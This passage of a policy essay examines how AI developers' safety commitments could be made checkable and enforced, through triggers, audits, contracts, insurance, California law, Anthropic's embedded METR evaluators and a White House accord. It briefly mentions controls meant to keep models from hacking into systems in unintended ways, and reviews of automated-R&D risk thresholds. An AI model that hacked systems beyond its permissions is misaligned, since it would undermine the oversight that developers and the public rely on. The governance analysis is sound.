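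| Part | Rewritten clause | Cost to Google | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google offers an update outside the company under a new name, or reports a benchmark score at least 10 points above the previous version's | It has to test some updates that are probably harmless | They can date the duty from Google's own announcements |
| Act | Google runs every test on a published list, using the exact version it will release | It cannot reuse results from a similar model | They need not argue about whether old results still apply |
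| Deadline | Google finishes before anyone outside the company can use the update | Some releases come later | Tests run after the release no longer count |
| Evidence | Google publishes the scores, test dates and version number on release day, and keeps the logs for five years | Some results may be embarrassing or useful to rivals | They can see on the day that a report is missing |
| Judge | An auditor that Google did not choose reads the logs and publishes a verdict within 30 days | It pays in fees and staff time, and may get an adverse verdict | They get a finding that does not depend on Google's reading of the clause |
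| Consequence | Google withdraws the update until it has published the missing results | It loses sales | They know in advance what a breach will cost |

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think would have met this trigger on release, because it scored more than 50 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. Google said at the time that its evaluations of the older model applied. The rewritten clause would have required Google to test the exact version it released, whichever model Deep Think was running on.

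The new clause would be a real burden. Google released four Flash models in 106 days in 2026, so an extra week of testing for each would have taken four of about fifteen weeks, although some of that work could overlap with other preparations. Google could also avoid the trigger by keeping the old name and no longer reporting the benchmark on which the update did best. The clause doesn't cover a model that only Google's staff use, because outsiders cannot tell when internal use began.

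An outsider with limited bargaining power may have to choose which parts to ask for, and some are worth little alone. Suppose that when a developer breaks the original clause, outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of showing that the clause applied and, if they do, a 25 per cent chance of showing that the developer skipped the tests. They then establish about 6 per cent of breaches. If keeping the promise costs 10 and exposure costs 40, as in the earlier invented figures, a developer that breaks the promise expects to lose only 2.5.

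A datable trigger might raise the first chance to 95 per cent, and published evidence might raise the second to 95 per cent. With only one of these changes, the developer's expected loss is 9.5, still less than the cost of keeping the promise. With both, it is about 36. A customer that wins only one of these concessions may therefore not change how the developer behaves.

### Why California's law can discourage precise promises

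California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they write. This gives outsiders an authority that can judge breaches and penalize them, but it also makes each precise promise a legal risk for developers.

Anthropic's missed deadline of 2024 shows how a precise commitment can expose a developer to penalties that a vague one would avoid. If a large developer promised tests every three months in its legal framework today and finished a round three days late, it might owe a penalty. A competitor that had promised "regular" tests and ran them once a year would probably owe nothing. Even a careful developer that tests four times a year and finishes 95 per cent of its rounds on time will miss a deadline about once every five years.

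The obvious remedy is to set minimum content for every framework. If every framework must state the longest interval between tests, no developer can avoid the risk of a provable breach by leaving the interval out. California's law lists topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. But it requires developers to describe how they "approach" these topics, and a developer can do that without making any commitment that it could later be shown to have broken. It would be more useful to require specific facts, such as who approves a release and which test results the company will publish.

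Developers could still promise only the minimum, since anything above it would add legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by charging a lower penalty when a developer promptly reports its own missed deadline and the delay did no harm. They could also limit penalties to breaches of the minimum and treat any promise above it as an ordinary public statement, which must not be misleading. Either change would make it safer for developers to make ambitious promises, but would also somewhat reduce the consequences of breaking them.

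### One document for the law and another for the public

Developers can also respond to this risk by putting their legal duties in a separate document, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic with its Frontier Compliance Framework. Each company also has an older voluntary policy.

The suspicion is that a company will promise a lot in its voluntary document, which earns it credit, and little in its legal document, which it must answer for in court. This describes Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic's voluntary policy is more detailed than its legal document, whereas each of OpenAI's two documents goes further than the other on some points. xAI has not split its promises this way. The framework it published just before California's law took effect is both its public policy and its legal document.

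There is a decent argument for keeping voluntary safety policies separate from legal frameworks. If the law penalised breaches of every safety document companies published, they might withdraw the ambitious ones. A voluntary policy can also include experiments that a lawyer would never approve for a legal framework.

Besides the rule about compliance with the framework, California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with the same exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that claimed to have followed its voluntary policy when it knew it hadn't could violate this rule, but one that broke the policy and said nothing might not.

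Outsiders can ask a developer with two documents to publish a list of the promises that appear in only one of them, and to say which document governs when they conflict. The list would take little work to produce and would show customers which of the promises they rely on carry a legal penalty if broken.

### What each lever can reach

Outsiders differ in what they can see and in what they can do about it.

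| Lever | What it lets someone observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum content under the EU Code | The AI Office sees frameworks and model reports, and the Commission can demand more | The public may see only summaries |
| Compulsory audits | Internal records that the auditor has a right to open | An audit against a vague promise gives a vague answer |
| Purchase contracts | Whatever the contract entitles the customer to see | Most customers accept the seller's standard terms |
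| Insurance | The developer's answers before the insurer agrees to cover it | Insurers care about insured losses, not all harm |
| Investor demands | Private briefings for large investors and public filings for the rest | Investors may profit from the breach |
| Deception claims | Public statements at first, then internal files through legal demands | The statement must be specific enough to be false |
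| Reading ambiguity against the drafter | Nothing new | It settles the meaning of a promise, not whether the developer kept it |

The EU Code comes closest to solving the drafting problem, because a signatory must define tiers of risk and link safeguards to them. It is less exact about outside evaluators, who should have "appropriate" access to a model. The Code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree about it, as they could about a clause in a company framework.

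Illinois will require annual independent audits under its SB 315 from 2028. Because the audits are annual, outsiders will at least notice if one doesn't happen. How much they learn from an audit will depend on the standard the auditor uses. If the auditor checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, and the framework calls for a "holistic judgment", the auditor can confirm only that the developer made one. Two California bills deal with who does the checking. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, and SB 813 provided for private bodies to certify developers' safety. A register would help outsiders find out whether an auditor had a record of approving everything, but it could not make an unclear promise auditable.

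A purchase contract can contain all six parts. If a hospital group buys access to a model, its contract could attach a dated copy of the developer's safety framework, require the developer to report any breach within five days, let an independent auditor settle disputes, and entitle the hospitals to a refund if the auditor finds a breach. The hospitals could then rely on that copy even if the developer later published a weaker framework. Getting these terms would take a large buyer, such as a government department or a bank, because a small one has little chance of changing a standard contract. Such contracts are often confidential, so the public might not hear of a breach that every large customer knew about. A hospital will also bargain harder over errors in patients' records than over a danger mostly to people outside the hospital.

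Insurers are better placed to ask awkward questions because they can refuse cover. Developers have a reason to answer accurately, since an insurer may later be able to reject a claim if the application contained a false answer. This works best for plain facts, such as whether someone outside the company has tested a safeguard. It works badly for the largest risks, because no insurer will cover an unlimited loss, and a developer that cannot insure against a catastrophe gets no discount for preventing one.

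When a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, investors gain new ways to put pressure on it. If the company misstates an important fact, shareholders and the securities regulator can bring claims against it. Shareholders can also ask the board to report on the company's safety promises. But they share in the profits from a model released too early, unlike most of the people it might harm, so an investor who discovers a profitable breach may not disclose it.

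The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. They generally must show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to the customer's choice. Unlike journalists, they can demand internal documents. However, courts tend to treat vague boasts as ordinary sales talk. It is almost impossible to prove "We care deeply about safety" false, while a single untested model would disprove "We test every model before release." Deception law therefore shares a defect with California's duty to follow a framework, which is that a developer can reduce its legal risk by saying less.

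An old rule of contract law, that courts should read ambiguous terms against whoever drafted them, works in the opposite direction. Courts often apply it to insurance policies. If an exclusion is unclear, the customer gets the benefit of the doubt because the insurer could have written it more clearly. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have lost the argument about what its clause meant when it conceded that its wording on GPT-5.3-Codex was "ambiguous".

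The rule does not automatically apply to a safety framework, because a framework is a public statement and not a contract with its readers. Courts also tend to give the defendant the benefit of the doubt when a state seeks a penalty. Customers could write the rule into their contracts, and a legislature could apply it to frameworks, perhaps for orders to correct a breach but not for fines. Clumsy drafting would then cause some false alarms about honest developers, who could avoid most of them by publishing a clarification before the clause next applied.

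### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

All of these levers work only if someone can see inside the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish evidence and conclusions drawn from it. Anthropic also said evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

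Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the same information.

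The publication terms matter most, because none of the twelve frameworks in the SaferAI study promised outside testers the freedom to publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Anthropic seems to have compromised somewhat to reach these terms. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

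Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which has the highest of the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Under any of these terms, a developer could truthfully say that "independent evaluators" had examined its model, so a customer who asks for outside evaluation should also ask whether the evaluator could have published a bad result.

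The arrangement supplies two of the six parts, evidence and a judge. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that embedded evaluators can "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". But METR cannot add a trigger or a deadline that Anthropic left out of a commitment, and it has no power to penalise a breach.

Two reports from November 2026, produced by a separate project that began before the October arrangement, show how much a well-informed judge can determine when a trigger is unclear. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August risk report and much other internal data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but they thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the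 company's early-warning threshold. No journalist could have established that much, yet it would still not be enough to prove a breach of a promise that depended on the threshold.

The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much depends on the redaction terms. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings relied on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

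Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a reasonable safety argument for secrecy, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. The narrower categories agreed in October might not have changed the outcome, because Anthropic considers details of how a company trains its models sensitive.

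Readers of a redacted report have to take its conclusions partly on trust, but they know that something is missing, which is much better than a developer being able to block a report without anyone learning that it existed. Any outsider who commissions or relies on an evaluation can ask for a similar disclosure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides a useful model by stating that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so this kind of access is not limited to one unusual company.

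An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, to assess it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy. Anthropic also chose METR, and could presumably choose a different evaluator next time.

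### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four undertakings. Each company will:

- put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways
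- give an internal team the job of making sure that those controls work
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess the same thing
- designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the controls and receive reports from the auditors

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Nobody can sue a company merely for failing to do what it agreed to.

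Even a court with the power to enforce the accord would struggle to know what to enforce. The undertakings set no deadline for companies to have their controls in place, and "robust" and "thorough" are both vague. Companies must send audit reports to the board committee, but not to the public. The accord does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company can therefore choose a friendly auditor, agree on an easy test and keep the report private without clearly breaching the accord.

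Two of the undertakings, to have an external auditor and a board committee for this purpose, are easier to check than the others because journalists can ask a company to name both. A signatory that still could not name them after a year would struggle to show that it had complied, even without a deadline. If a company told its customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when none had, it could also face a deception claim. The false statement would be the legal wrong, and the accord would serve only as evidence of what the company meant by it.

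The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Legislators who did so would have to decide who counts as independent, how often an audit must happen and what the auditor may publish, all of which the accord leaves to the companies.

### If the developer withdraws the promise

A developer asked for checkable promises may make fewer of them, or remove those it has already made, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause. No wording can stop a company from revising a voluntary policy, but outsiders can ask for time to react to any changes.

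California's law allows a developer to change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. The public may learn of a weaker promise only after it has taken effect. A better rule would require developers to publish a change first and wait, perhaps for 90 days, before relying on it. They would also have to apply the old version to any model already in training. A developer that found a rule dangerous or impossible to follow could still ask the outside judge for an immediate exception.

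Notice would also have helped when Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson, asked about the promise in May 2025, called the 2023 policy containing it "outdated" and referred to a revision made in October 2024. Anthropic had changed its system about seven months before most outsiders had any reason to look. If it had announced that October that it was removing the promise, outsiders could have objected while the decision was still open.

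Customers can protect themselves further by attaching a dated version of the policy to their contracts, with a right to leave if the developer weakens it. The developer can still withdraw its promise without committing a breach, but it then loses some of what it gained by making the promise.

### If the developer meets the measure and misses the purpose

A company can do what a checkable clause requires without making anyone safer. Anthropic promised regular reports on the risks from its models, and in August 2026 it published one. An outsider checking only for publication would have marked the promise as kept. But after seeing the internal data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI research, KSL reports. METR had also concluded, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that the February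 report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

Outsiders should ask for more than a checklist of narrow promises. Such promises make it easy to check whether a report exists, but only an evaluator with a broad remit can judge whether the report gives an accurate picture. METR could do so because it had access to the private version and was free to publish its disagreement.

An auditor can also make a measure harder to game by choosing what to inspect after the work is done. If a developer knows that the auditor will examine one of its next four releases but not which one, it can't save its best testing for that release. But most breaches will escape inspection. If the inspections are the only way to catch a breach, the penalty has to be four times as large to deter breaches as effectively as auditing every release would.

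Developers should have to publish a fixed set of results whether or not they also face broad inspections, because the threat of an audit can lead well-regarded companies to publish less when disclosure is voluntary.

### If nobody punishes the breach

The last objection is the most serious, because even a promise whose breach is easily detected can achieve little if the breach has no consequence. For example, in its draft framework of 10 February 2025, xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months. This promise was unusually checkable, because anyone could see whether the document had appeared by the deadline. The Midas Project noticed that it was missing after the deadline passed on 10 May, and reporters wrote about it, but xAI did not publish its final framework until 20 August, 102 days late.

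xAI appears to have suffered no penalty for the delay. No regulator had the power to fine it for missing a voluntary deadline. In July, with the framework still overdue, the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, on similar terms to contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The department was well placed to make the framework a condition of the contract.

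Corporate climate promises provide a larger sample. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies that had set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. Of these, 88 companies (9 per cent) missed their targets, and another 320 (31 per cent) stopped reporting on theirs without disclosing the outcome. Nearly four in five of the companies with no reported success therefore stopped reporting instead of reporting a failure.

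The companies that did report failure do not seem to have suffered for it, even though outsiders could read their reports. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in their share prices, the tone of their media coverage or their environmental ratings, and no significant change in the number of shareholder proposals on the environment. Yet companies' media coverage and environmental ratings had improved when they first announced their targets.

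Finding no significant reaction doesn't prove there was none, especially with only 88 failures to study. Investors may have expected some of these companies to miss their targets and adjusted their views years earlier. AI developers also get much closer attention than a typical company with an emissions target. Months of criticism over Gemini 2.5 Pro led Google to name its outside testers, but few missed deadlines will draw that much criticism.

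Under the earlier condition, M × L > g, raising monitorability does nothing if L is close to zero. The remedy is to set the consequence when the developer makes the promise, while it still wants the credit, and to give the right of enforcement to someone who gains from using it. A customer entitled to a refund has a reason to read the audit, while a public official may have more urgent cases. If a developer sold $5 billion of services a year under contracts that promised 2 per cent back after a confirmed breach, one missed commitment would cost it $100 million, a hundred times the maximum penalty for a single violation in California.
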